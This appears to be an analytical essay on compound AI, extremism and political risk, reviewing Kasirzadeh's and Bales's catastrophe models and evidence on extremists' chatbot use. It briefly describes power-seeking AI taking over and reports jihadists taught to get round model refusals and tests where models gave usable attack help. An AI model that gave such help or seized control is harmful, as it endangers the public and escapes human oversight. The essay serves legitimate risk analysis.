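# Compound risk from AI misuse, armed extremism and political instability: analysing a possible "perfect storm"

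## What a "perfect storm" of threats means

Compound risk is risk from two or more hazards whose combined probability or harm differs from what an analyst would find by studying each hazard separately. A hazard is an event or process that could cause harm. Nuclear engineers have studied compound risk for decades because an earthquake can disable several safety systems at once. More recently, some researchers, including the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales, have argued that artificial intelligence could contribute to catastrophe through several interacting disruptions, and not only through a single decisive event. A society might survive each disruption alone but fail when they occur together. People often call such a convergence a "perfect storm".

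Three hazards matter most here. The first is an AI-enabled attack, in which people use AI to do harm. For example, an extortion gang might use an AI model to find a way into a hospital's computers and then lock the patient records. How much the AI matters depends on its uplift, which is the extra ability to do harm that it gives the gang compared with the other tools available. If the gang could get in the same way with ordinary hacking software, the uplift is small.

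Armed extremism is the activity of organised groups, of any ideology, that prepare for or use violence for political ends. One example is a group of a dozen people who train with rifles and plan to kidnap a state governor. A militia is a private armed group that trains or acts as a military or security force without state authority. Some militias are also armed extremist groups, but not every militia is violent.

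Institutional breakdown is the failure of a core state function, such as transferring power lawfully or enforcing court rulings. A clear example would be a president who loses an election but stays in office, and no court or legislature can make him leave.

### From a fishing boat to risk analysis

In October 1991 the *Andrea Gail*, a swordfishing boat from Gloucester, Massachusetts, sank in an Atlantic storm with six men aboard. The journalist Sebastian Junger told the story in his 1997 bestseller *The Perfect Storm*. The Seattle Times' *Catchy idiom finds linguistic need* (2002) recounts that the storm in the book grew out of three weather systems that happened to meet: cold Canadian air, a disruption of the usual westerly winds, and moisture left over from a dying hurricane. The title came out of a 1993 conversation in which Bob Case, a National Weather Service forecaster, struggled to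 explain the meteorology to Junger, though each man credits the other with the phrase.

Junger and Case also meant different things by the phrase. Junger's foreword defines a perfect storm as one that "could not possibly have been worse", a line that the language writer Michael Quinion quotes in World Wide Words' *Perfect storm*. (Quinion also notes that forecasters were using the phrase by 1936.) Case told a reporter for the Los Angeles Times' *A storm is downgraded to a cliche* that the storm "wasn't the biggest, wasn't the worst, wasn't the most deadly", and he did not put it in the top ten. He was struck by the combination of Hurricane Grace and a northeaster, which were both unremarkable alone and had to meet at the right time and place.

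The useful meaning of "perfect storm" for risk analysis is Case's, a rare coincidence of known events that are each manageable alone but together cause a disaster.

"Perfect storm" had become a cliché by the time risk analysts examined it. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst and engineer at Stanford University, complained that people in industry and government were using the phrase as an excuse to wait for an accident before acting. She made the same complaint about "black swan", the popular name for an event that nobody could have imagined, and argued that the two images represent different types of uncertainty.

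Perfect storms and black swans involve different kinds of uncertainty. Someone who throws a die she knows is fair cannot predict which face will come up, but she knows each has a one in six chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness. If the die may be loaded, she does not know the probabilities either, and that is epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge. Perfect storms involve mainly randomness, because the component events are familiar and the uncertainty is about whether they will happen together. Black swans come from missing knowledge, in the extreme case from not knowing that a phenomenon exists.

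An analyst can do more about a perfect storm than about a black swan, because people have already observed its component events and how they depend on one another. Paté-Cornell counts AIDS among the very few true black swans, according to a Stanford University release, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk* (2012). Nobody could have put a probability on AIDS beforehand, and the best defence was to watch for early signals and respond fast.

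Her main example is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which some called a perfect storm of mishaps. Claims Journal (2012) reports the figures from her paper. The tsunami that struck the plant was 14 metres high, but the designers had planned for 5.7 metres, based on the waves that reached that coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Yet historical records described an earthquake in 869 whose tsunami ran four kilometres inland, and another in 1611 with waves of perhaps 20 metres.

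Fukushima suits Paté-Cornell's argument because the neglected evidence concerned the same coast and the same kind of event. It is harder to say how well the argument fits the three hazards above. Political violence and disputed elections have long histories, but there is almost no record of attacks with the newest AI systems, and the tools keep changing. Any estimate of a perfect storm that includes such attacks therefore has to account for missing knowledge as well as chance. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts that history can mislead in politics, because a country's stable past may not reveal its risk of revolution. Her remedy is Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief based on all the available information, including expert judgement, and so covers both types of uncertainty in one number. She offers that number to help people decide what to prepare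 for, not as a prediction of catastrophe.

### The objection that crises are not bad luck

Some researchers think the metaphor is misleading. In work at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, the political scientists Michael Lawrence and Thomas Homer-Dixon and their colleagues argue that "perfect storm" makes a cluster of crises sound like temporary bad luck. In their view, today's crises trigger and worsen one another, so governments can't expect them to pass on their own.

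This is a fair criticism of how politicians use the phrase, but it fits the storm itself less well. The National Park Service describes how the 1991 system absorbed Hurricane Grace, so its parts interacted physically. The criticism also doesn't describe Paté-Cornell's use, since she treats perfect storms as a typical case of what analysts miss when they assume that failures are independent. John Beddington, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, also used the phrase for connected problems. In his summary in *Gordon Conway chaired the Royal Geographical Society 'A Perfect Storm Ahead' Meeting*, he warned of a "perfect storm" by 2030 from pressures on food, energy, water and climate, and saw an "intrinsic link" between them.

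Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and their colleagues prefer the word "polycrisis". The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze made it popular in 2022. *Understanding polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Cascade definition of a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. At any scale, a polycrisis consists of crises in several systems that are causally connected, not just simultaneous. The connection makes their combined harm different from, and usually greater than, the sum of their separate harms.

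Systemic risk, an older and narrower idea, is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not only one of its parts. In the financial crisis of 2008, for example, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers froze money that the Reserve Primary Fund, a supposedly very safe money market fund, had invested there. The fund had to price its shares below a dollar, and credit markets everywhere seized up. This all happened within the financial system. A polycrisis would add crises in other systems, such as food and politics, each connected to the financial one.

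Lehman's collapse also illustrates the difference between a stress and a trigger. A stress is a slow process that makes a system less able to absorb shocks, and a trigger is a fast event that pushes a stressed system into crisis. In Mark and colleagues' example of a bridge, corrosion of the supports is the stress and a sudden burst of extreme wind is the trigger. In politics, growing distrust can be a stress and an assassination a trigger. Either one alone may not be enough to cause a crisis, which is why people looking for "the cause" so often stop at the most recent dramatic event.

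Researchers disagree about when a crisis begins. The Cascade group dates it from the start of serious harm. Mark and colleagues date it earlier, from the period of high danger when decisions can still prevent the harm. Under their definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 counts even though neither side launched nuclear missiles. The two definitions therefore give different counts of past crises.

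### Is "polycrisis" anything new?

The word "polycrisis" gained attention at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and critics responded within days. In *So we’re in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, published in The Business Standard, the columnist Andreas Kluth agreed that the world's problems interlock but asked what was new. He argued that many interacting factors also brought down the Western Roman Empire, and that "feedback loop" and "tipping point" already describe how such problems interact.

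In *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, Daniel Drezner (2023), a professor of international politics, was more sympathetic to the worry but thought the word was a distraction. He pointed out that a major European war, a pandemic, inflation and democracies turning inward describe the years around 1920 as well as those around 2020. The idea reminded him of Thomas Malthus's failed prediction that population would outrun food, and he feared that charts in which everything causes everything else would leave people feeling helpless.

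Drezner's most serious argument is that crises sometimes relieve one another instead of making each other worse. China's "zero Covid" lockdowns slowed its economy, and the weak demand helped to hold down inflation elsewhere. When Russia cut energy exports to Europe, an unusually mild winter, probably connected with climate change, reduced the need for heating. The Cascade researchers accept that this can happen but judge that interactions will more often make things worse. Drezner replies that they also describe these systems as too complex for anyone to predict cause and effect, and that this leaves them little ground for the judgement.

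In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon answers the charge that nothing has changed by arguing that human societies have become more connected and more homogeneous. He compares them to a field of genetically identical corn, where a blight spreads easily between neighbouring stalks and harms each of them equally. Internet use rose from almost nothing in 1980 to 60 per cent of the world's population in 2020, and a new pathogen now takes weeks to travel round the world, compared with years for cholera in the nineteenth century. Much of the world also runs on the same few operating systems, so a ransomware attack on standardised software can damage health and energy services in many places.

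That is a good reply to Kluth, and to Drezner's comparison with the 1920s. It is a much weaker reply to Drezner's point about direction, because dense connections can spread relief as well as harm. An attack may divide a country or unite it, and nobody can predict which from the number of connections. A claim about three particular hazards in one country therefore depends less on whether the global situation is new than on whether each supposed effect exists, how strong it is, and whether it worsens or eases the other hazards.

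Tooze has since backed away from "polycrisis" as a general description. In 2025 he wrote that it "no longer seems so apt", because the choices of particular people now explain more than anonymous forces do (Tooze (2025), in *Polycrisis revisited*). This matters especially for armed extremism, because extremists plan their actions and the image of a storm leaves that out.

### Four ways in which hazards combine

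A riverside town that depends on electric pumps to keep floodwater out of its lower streets could suffer a flood and a power cut in the same week. There are four basic ways this could happen.

Hazards can create compound risk even when they coincide by chance. For example, an old transformer may burn out in the same week that a river floods, with neither event causing the other. The joint probability, meaning the probability that both happen within the stated period, is then the product of their separate probabilities. The harm can still exceed the sum of the harm from a flood and a power cut in different months, because the same crews have to deal with both and response capacity (the people, money, knowledge and public trust with which a society handles emergencies) runs short.

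Two events may have a common driver, a condition that raises the probability of several hazards at once. For example, a storm can flood a river and knock down power lines. The flood doesn't cause the power cut, but multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both. In Paté-Cornell's political example, a coup d'état can affect all the parties competing for power at the same time and may make an insurrection more likely to succeed.

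One event may also cause the other, as when the river floods the electrical substation and cuts off the power. The direction of causation matters because a wall around the substation would prevent the power cut but not the flood.

The last possibility is a feedback loop, in which a chain of effects strengthens or weakens its own cause. The flood cuts the power, the pumps stop, the water rises further and reaches more electrical equipment, and more pumps stop. A loop can also reduce the flooding, for example if rising water prompts the town to bring in diesel pumps.

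A logbook that records only "flood and power cut, same week" is consistent with all four explanations. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know the order of events and what caused each one. Where the town should spend its money depends on which explanation is right. Buried cables protect against the gale, the wall protects the substation, and a generator for the pumps breaks the feedback loop. Spare capacity is the best protection against pure coincidence.

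The same distinctions apply to, for example, the United States over five years. An AI-enabled attack on election computers and a kidnapping plot by an armed extremist group might happen in the same autumn by chance. Growing distrust of government could be a common driver, bringing recruits to the group and making officials more willing to defy the courts. The attack might cause institutional breakdown more directly if it delayed the count and officials used the delay as a pretext for refusing to certify the result. There would be a feedback loop if that refusal brought armed groups onto the streets and election workers resigned out of fear, making the next count slower and easier to dispute.

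Unlike weather systems, extremist groups can also time their actions in response to other events. A group that reads about the delayed count can decide to act that week. From the dates alone, the attack and the group's violence would look like a coincidence, although the attack had caused the group to act when it did.

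## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that several threats could combine and end in catastrophe is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a place, a date or how much harm would count as a catastrophe. The published versions are more specific, but they are mostly about AI and the whole world, not three threats in one country.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, gave an early and modest version of the claim. They took their main idea, the existential risk factor, from the philosopher Toby Ord. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to it, without being one itself. The usual example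 is a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI could be a risk factor even without reaching human-level intelligence. For instance, governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less, neglect safety and drift closer to war. This version is fairly easy to examine because it concerns familiar dangers that AI would make more likely.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

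In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that AI's smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Most writing on the subject is about a superintelligent machine that escapes human control. In the best-known thought experiment, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips converts everything, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive". She quotes Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in sum.

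Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions. Society survives each one, but together they wear down its resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The damage comes from many separate AI systems, each harming a few parts of society, and spreads wherever those parts connect. The decisive hypothesis instead involves one machine that reaches every important system at once.

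She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The manipulation comes from deepfakes and from propaganda that AI systems tailor to each person. People who have fallen for one false story are easier to fool with the next, and eventually the public can hardly hold a rational debate. Insecurity takes several forms. Criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and they link hijacked devices into networks that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Fakes become so convincing that people can't verify an official document or even a message from a friend.

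Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people start to censor themselves in case they are being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, and AI trading systems make markets less stable. AI systems also erode rights by routinely collecting private data and singling people out for unfair scrutiny.

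The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already weakened financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail in the confusion. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

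Kasirzadeh's thought experiment explains the hypothesis well, but its trigger makes it a poor test. She writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest and might devastate a healthy society too. To find out whether the accumulated damage matters, an analyst would have to imagine the same attack on a world without the earlier manipulation, surveillance and job losses, and compare the results.

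Kasirzadeh also gives no values for the critical thresholds at which, she says, disruptions become existential. She leaves these to later work, which she thinks should draw on risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and constant monitoring. Without them the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because however many disruptions a society absorbs, a defender can say that it has not reached the threshold yet.

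Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic supports only half of her case, because it showed both that a shock can travel fast and that economies can recover from a very large one. The second objection is that the model is too complex to predict anything. She considers the complexity an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that people should monitor. But people monitoring them still need to know what level is alarming, so the missing threshold matters here too. She concedes much of this, and ends by calling for simulations, clear warning levels and better ways to calculate how small risks combine.

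In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says she would like researchers to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. She draws on the example of a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but they still coped with shocks because an overstretched bank could borrow from another. The system was becoming fragile, but no failure was alarming enough to bring stricter rules. Since the crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

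Her suggestion lets researchers test the accumulative hypothesis without waiting for a collapse. If AI's small harms are gradually weakening a society, shocks of the same size should do more damage over time, or take longer to recover from. If hospitals recover from similar cyberattacks faster in 2030 than they did in 2025, that is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for hospitals.

Vredenburgh also worries that a rule against taking serious risks might never stop the build-up, because each new AI system adds so little risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers whose work she was discussing, replied that the total must pass any fixed limit at some point, even if it is hard to tell when. That is true in principle, but a limit is of little use to an analyst if nobody can tell when it has been passed. They also make the more practical point that how a danger builds up is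 a separate question from what harm it does. AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once, while a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors living at subsistence level. Interacting systems can also fail quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes.

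Other researchers have adopted Kasirzadeh's distinction more often than they have tested it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that declining shared prosperity could lead to catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites it as related to its own account of how people could gradually lose influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends it to repeated everyday use of AI, using a scenario it labels illustrative and "not evidence".

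### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into steps, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. A threat model is a systematic study of particular ways AI might lead to catastrophe, by which Bales means existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Bales compares this to how NASA engineers study what could go wrong with a mission without claiming that it will.

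He assumes that the next few decades will resemble the present in some important ways. No single actor will dominate the world. Change will speed up, but people will still be able to keep pace with it, at least with the help of AI tools. No AI agent will pursue its goal as insatiably as the paperclip machine. He also assumes that AI will become much more capable and widely used. These assumptions exclude the familiar AI takeover story, so the trouble has to start with more ordinary harms.

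In the model, Bales then makes three claims, which he names in capitals. HARMS is the claim that AI will do several distinct kinds of harm. People may misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons, and it may cause accidents. It may also lower wages, raise unemployment and concentrate wealth and power without anybody intending it. To show the scale, he cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he judged that language models' hacking abilities were still rudimentary. They no longer are, so this part of his case is now stronger.

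INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total damage is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

INTERACTION carries most of the weight. Bales could have argued for it one pair of harms at a time, but he looks for something more general, namely damage to society's response capacity. A society that is worse at handling problems will suffer more from all of them. He describes four ways in which AI could cause such damage:

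- Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Drawing on the work of Peter Turchin, and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales describes ambitious people who can't get into the elite and so try to overthrow it, with support from an alienated public. The conflict, which may include coup attempts, weakens the state.
- Dealing with AI's harms could use up the available people and money. Covid-19 did this in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the worst moments. Repeated disasters can also exhaust people's will to respond.
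- Rich people could shelter in private hospitals and gated communities. They would then know less about the harms and have less reason to do anything about them, although they hold much of the power to act.
- Disinformation and very rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what is wrong.

Bales sees three routes from this weakened state to existential catastrophe, all of which he calls speculative. A few people, companies or countries could use AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons to gain so much power that nobody can remove them. Competition could push organisations to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, until humans no longer steer society and the systems harm human wellbeing by pursuing easily measured targets such as GDP. Or power-seeking AI could take over after all, because a divided society in which AI already held much of the power would be easier to overpower.

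The four mechanisms mostly describe governments losing capacity, but the story ends with an unshakeable dictatorship, which needs a very capable government. Bales suggests that state capacity might fall in some countries and rise in others, or that coup leaders might overthrow weak governments and then build strong ones. Both are possible, so an analyst who finds that response capacity is falling still has to say what that decline is likely to lead to.

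The model deliberately omits AI's benefits and the interactions that reduce harm. AI may help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, and it may make governments more effective. A dramatic accident may lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales mentions these possibilities but sets them aside, because he wants to understand the futures in which things go badly wrong and expects harmful effects to dominate in them. That is a reasonable way to study a failure, but it can't show how likely the failure is. Drezner's point that crises sometimes relieve one another applies directly to INTERACTION, and any estimate of the probability has to include the helpful effects.

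Bales claims only that each step is plausible enough to deserve more study, but a chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that HARMS has an 80 per cent chance of being true, that INTERACTION has a 50 per cent chance if HARMS is true, and that CATASTROPHE has a 5 per cent chance if both are. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2 per cent. This result depends heavily on CATASTROPHE, the step with the least evidence. It doesn't refute Bales, because even a 2 per cent chance would be alarming when humanity's future is at stake.

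His wording of CATASTROPHE is also weaker than it looks. As he acknowledges in a note, the claim could be true even if the interactions made no difference to whether the catastrophe happened. In a perfect storm the interactions must make a difference, because the component events are supposed to be manageable alone.

### The missing argument about armed groups

Armed domestic groups have only a small part in either account. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, "nations or non-state actors" turn to military force near the end, when the collapse is well under way, so their violence is mostly a result of the breakdown. Bales mentions that terrorist organisations might obtain biological weapons and that small groups could carry out disruptive attacks, which could spread suspicion. He doesn't ask what existing militias or extremist movements would do in a crisis, or whether they would make one more likely.

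Neither paper can therefore settle the claim about AI-enabled attacks, armed extremism and institutional breakdown. Supporting that claim requires showing that the danger would be clearly smaller without armed groups, and explaining what AI adds. Kasirzadeh and Bales both start from harms that AI causes, but political violence and disputed elections are much older than AI. Violence and election disputes could reinforce each other in a country where AI attacks did little damage, and the result might still be a disaster in which AI played little part.

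### Choosing the place, period, endpoint and comparison

Whether the claim covers one country or the whole world affects both the danger and the chance of rescue. Kasirzadeh and Bales write about the whole world, which cannot get outside help. A single country can get help from abroad, although foreign governments and criminals can also attack it.

The period matters because almost any hazard becomes likely over a long enough time. For example, a hazard with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years and about a 45 per cent chance in thirty. Two analysts who agree completely about the hazard can therefore publish very different probabilities if they choose different periods, and "the coming decades" is too vague a period for calculating one.

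The endpoint is the outcome whose probability the analyst wants to know. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three existential endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They stress that severe disruption is a much weaker claim than any of these. Anyone arguing for an existential endpoint has to explain how the first failure spreads, why nobody stops it and why the survivors can't rebuild, with separate support for each step. Evidence that an attack could black out a city supports only the possibility of a first failure.

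Below the existential level, which events count as catastrophes depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian would all meet a threshold of $100 billion in damage in the United States, though none of them killed as many as 2,000 people. A threshold of a million American deaths would exclude all three and, by most estimates, the Civil War and the influenza of 1918, but it would include Covid-19. A president who stayed in office unlawfully could end constitutional government without meeting either threshold.

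Some definitions join different units with an "or". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's standard for "severe harm": the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The review criticises the standard as vague, partly because the developer attaches no probabilities to specific risks. The "or" is also a problem because a stock market crash and a massacre could both qualify, though they need entirely different precautions.

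The analyst also needs a comparison case, and the right one depends on the question. To find out whether the threats are connected, the analyst compares their actual joint probability with what it would be if they were independent. To find out what AI contributes, the analyst compares the risk from the same extremists in the same country when they have AI and when they have only older tools. A government deciding what to spend money on would compare the country's risk with and without a particular safeguard. A large effect in one comparison doesn't imply an effect in the others.

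### The illustrative case: the United States over five years

The illustrative case covers the United States from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, which includes the 2028 presidential election and the transfer of power in January 2029. The case involves three events, A, E and I, with thresholds that another analyst could reasonably set higher or lower.

| Event | What has to happen | A past case that would fall short |
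|---|---|---|
| A: AI-enabled attack | The attack cuts off an essential service (electricity, water, fuel, hospital care or communications) to more than a million people for at least a week | The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, which stopped a major fuel pipeline for about five days |
| E: armed extremism | Organised armed violence for political ends kills at least 25 people in one calendar year | The Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016, in which a man acting alone killed 49 people |
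| I: institutional breakdown | The lawful winner of a presidential election can't take office on the constitutional date, or the federal government openly defies a final court ruling for more than 30 days | The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which delayed the count by hours but did not stop the new president from taking office on time |

One word in each definition could cause arguments later. In event A, "AI-enabled" means that AI gave the attackers substantial uplift, which excludes trivial uses such as correcting the spelling in an email. In event E, "organised" means that at least two people planned the violence together, so the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a small conspiracy that killed 168 people, would count. The threshold of 25 matches the number of deaths in a year that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a widely used source of data on wars, requires before it records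 an armed conflict.

Whether Event I has occurred depends on how "openly" is interpreted. Officials can obey a court slowly, or only on paper, and their supporters and opponents will describe the same conduct differently. It would be sensible to choose who will decide such cases, for example a panel of constitutional lawyers with different political views, before anyone knows which side the decision will favour.

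The definitions also must not overlap too much. If a cyberattack on hospitals killed 25 patients and counted as both A and E, the two would look connected only because the analyst had counted one attack twice. Event E therefore covers deaths from guns, bombs and other physical weapons, but not from computer attacks. An armed attack that prevented an inauguration could still count as both E and I, but only if it killed enough people and stopped the transfer of power.

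The perfect-storm claim for this case is that A, E and I are more likely to all happen within the five years than if they were independent, and that they would do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. Timing matters for the harm, since an attack in 2027 and a constitutional crisis in 2031 would both fall within the period but might be unrelated. Even if all three events happened in the same month, the country might recover, so evidence for this claim would support a warning about a national disaster, which is far short of the existential catastrophe that Kasirzadeh and Bales have in mind.

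Waiting until 2032 would barely test the claim. If the joint probability were 1 per cent, again only for illustration, the three events would fail to occur together 99 times out of 100, so five years without the combination would be almost no evidence against the estimate. The parts of the claim are easier to check. Past blackouts, attacks and disputed elections can show whether one kind of event tends to make another more likely, and whether the second then does more damage.

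## Measuring what AI adds to attacks

No AI-enabled attack in the United States is known to have cut off an essential service to more than a million people for a week (event A). Analysts can still learn from tests of AI models, trials with volunteers, and cases in which an attacker is known to have consulted a chatbot. But each kind of evidence measures something different, and showing that a model can do something is several steps away from showing that an attack has become more likely.

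For the gang that wants to lock a hospital's patient records, how much AI adds to the danger depends on five quantities:

- Capability is what the AI model can do in favourable conditions, such as finding a way into a test network.
- Access is whether the gang can get that help, since the developer may train the model to refuse or may close the gang's account.
- Intent is whether the gang wants to attack a hospital at all.
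- Uplift, as before, is the gang's gain from AI over its other tools.
- Success against real defences depends on the hospital: whether it has fixed its software, has staff watching the network, and can restore the records from a copy.

The yearly rate of successful attacks is the number of groups that want to attack, multiplied by how often each one tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups want to cause a week-long blackout, that each tries once a year, and that each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. The rate is 10 × 1 × 0.002 = 0.02 a year, or one success every fifty years on average. If AI doubles the chance of success but only five of the groups can get it to help, the rate rises to 0.03 a year. If no group wants to cause such a blackout, the rate is zero however good the models are.

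### Recorded use by violent actors

Extremists already use AI to prepare attacks, but the number of known cases is small. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in the Netherlands, has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (ICCT, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). The same paper analyses twelve plots that chatbots supported. For comparison, EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed, and arrested 486 people on suspicion of terrorism (Cook, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, 2026). The figures cover different places and periods, so they don't show what share of plots involve AI, but AI has a recorded role in only a minority of cases.

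VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) lists documented AI use in four attacks that went ahead: the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, the shooting at Florida State University, the bombing in Palm Springs, and the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025.

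None of this establishes that AI changed the outcome. To show that, an investigator would need evidence that the attackers couldn't have found the same information elsewhere, or would have failed if they had relied on other sources. None of the five attacks comes close to qualifying as event A. They are more relevant to event E, armed extremism, but its threshold requires an organised group.

The most detailed account of AI use by an armed group comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes interviewing former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 people. The former members told her that they began using AI years ago, and that it helped with weapons, planning and security before and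 during operations, and afterwards with reviewing what had gone wrong. Both main factions had specialist units that put questions to AI systems and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists came to their camps to teach selected leaders to use AI, including how to get round a model's refusals.

Former members believed that AI had made them more effective. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and that it learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. AI may have helped, but the commanders might have learned the same thing from losing 60 men. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. It is good evidence of intent and access, but much weaker evidence of uplift.

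Chatbots would probably attract violent groups even if they added little to the groups' capabilities. The terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke describe the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf. Chatbots fit that description well. Groups also use the same tool for different ends. VOX-Pol found that jihadists' AI-generated pictures largely avoid gore and human faces. The extreme right uses AI to turn past mass murderers into jokes.

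Most official and expert assessments describe gradual change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, and to strengthen counterterrorism tools. In *In Their Eyes*, Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed. Most of those reports date from 2025, so they contain little about the newest models.

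### What the counts miss

A case is counted only if somebody discovers both the plot and the AI use. Investigators may find a conversation on a suspect's phone or in a developer's records, but they are less likely to hear about someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Boko Haram's case shows that AI use can be missed, since it took face-to-face interviews to contradict the prevailing view that jihadists had been slow to adopt AI and used it largely for propaganda.

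Counts of AI-assisted plots can also overstate how much AI contributed. A single conversation with a chatbot can put a plot in the count, even if the plotter learned nothing he couldn't have found with a search engine. In August 2026 Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack, and alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning". Until they say what the AI did, analysts can't infer anything about uplift from the case.

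Tests of AI models don't have the detection problem, but they provide almost no information about intent, because a model's score doesn't depend on how many people want to misuse it.

Some tests do measure access. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32 per cent of the requests produced usable information, according to DW. ICCT says a third of the models gave helpful answers, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed the organisation's safety test. DW's figure counts requests, while the other two count models. The number of models matters more to a determined attacker than the average answer, because he needs only one model that gives him usable help. Juelich reports that in November 2026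 the US Government Accountability Office also obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

So refusals are a weak barrier, at least to general advice. It doesn't follow that the advice helps much.

### Trials that measure uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group AI, give a similar group the same tools without AI, and compare the results. Researchers have done this most often in biology, where they worry that AI could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. A biological attack would count as event A only if it deprived more than a million people of hospital care for a week, so these trials matter here mainly for their method.

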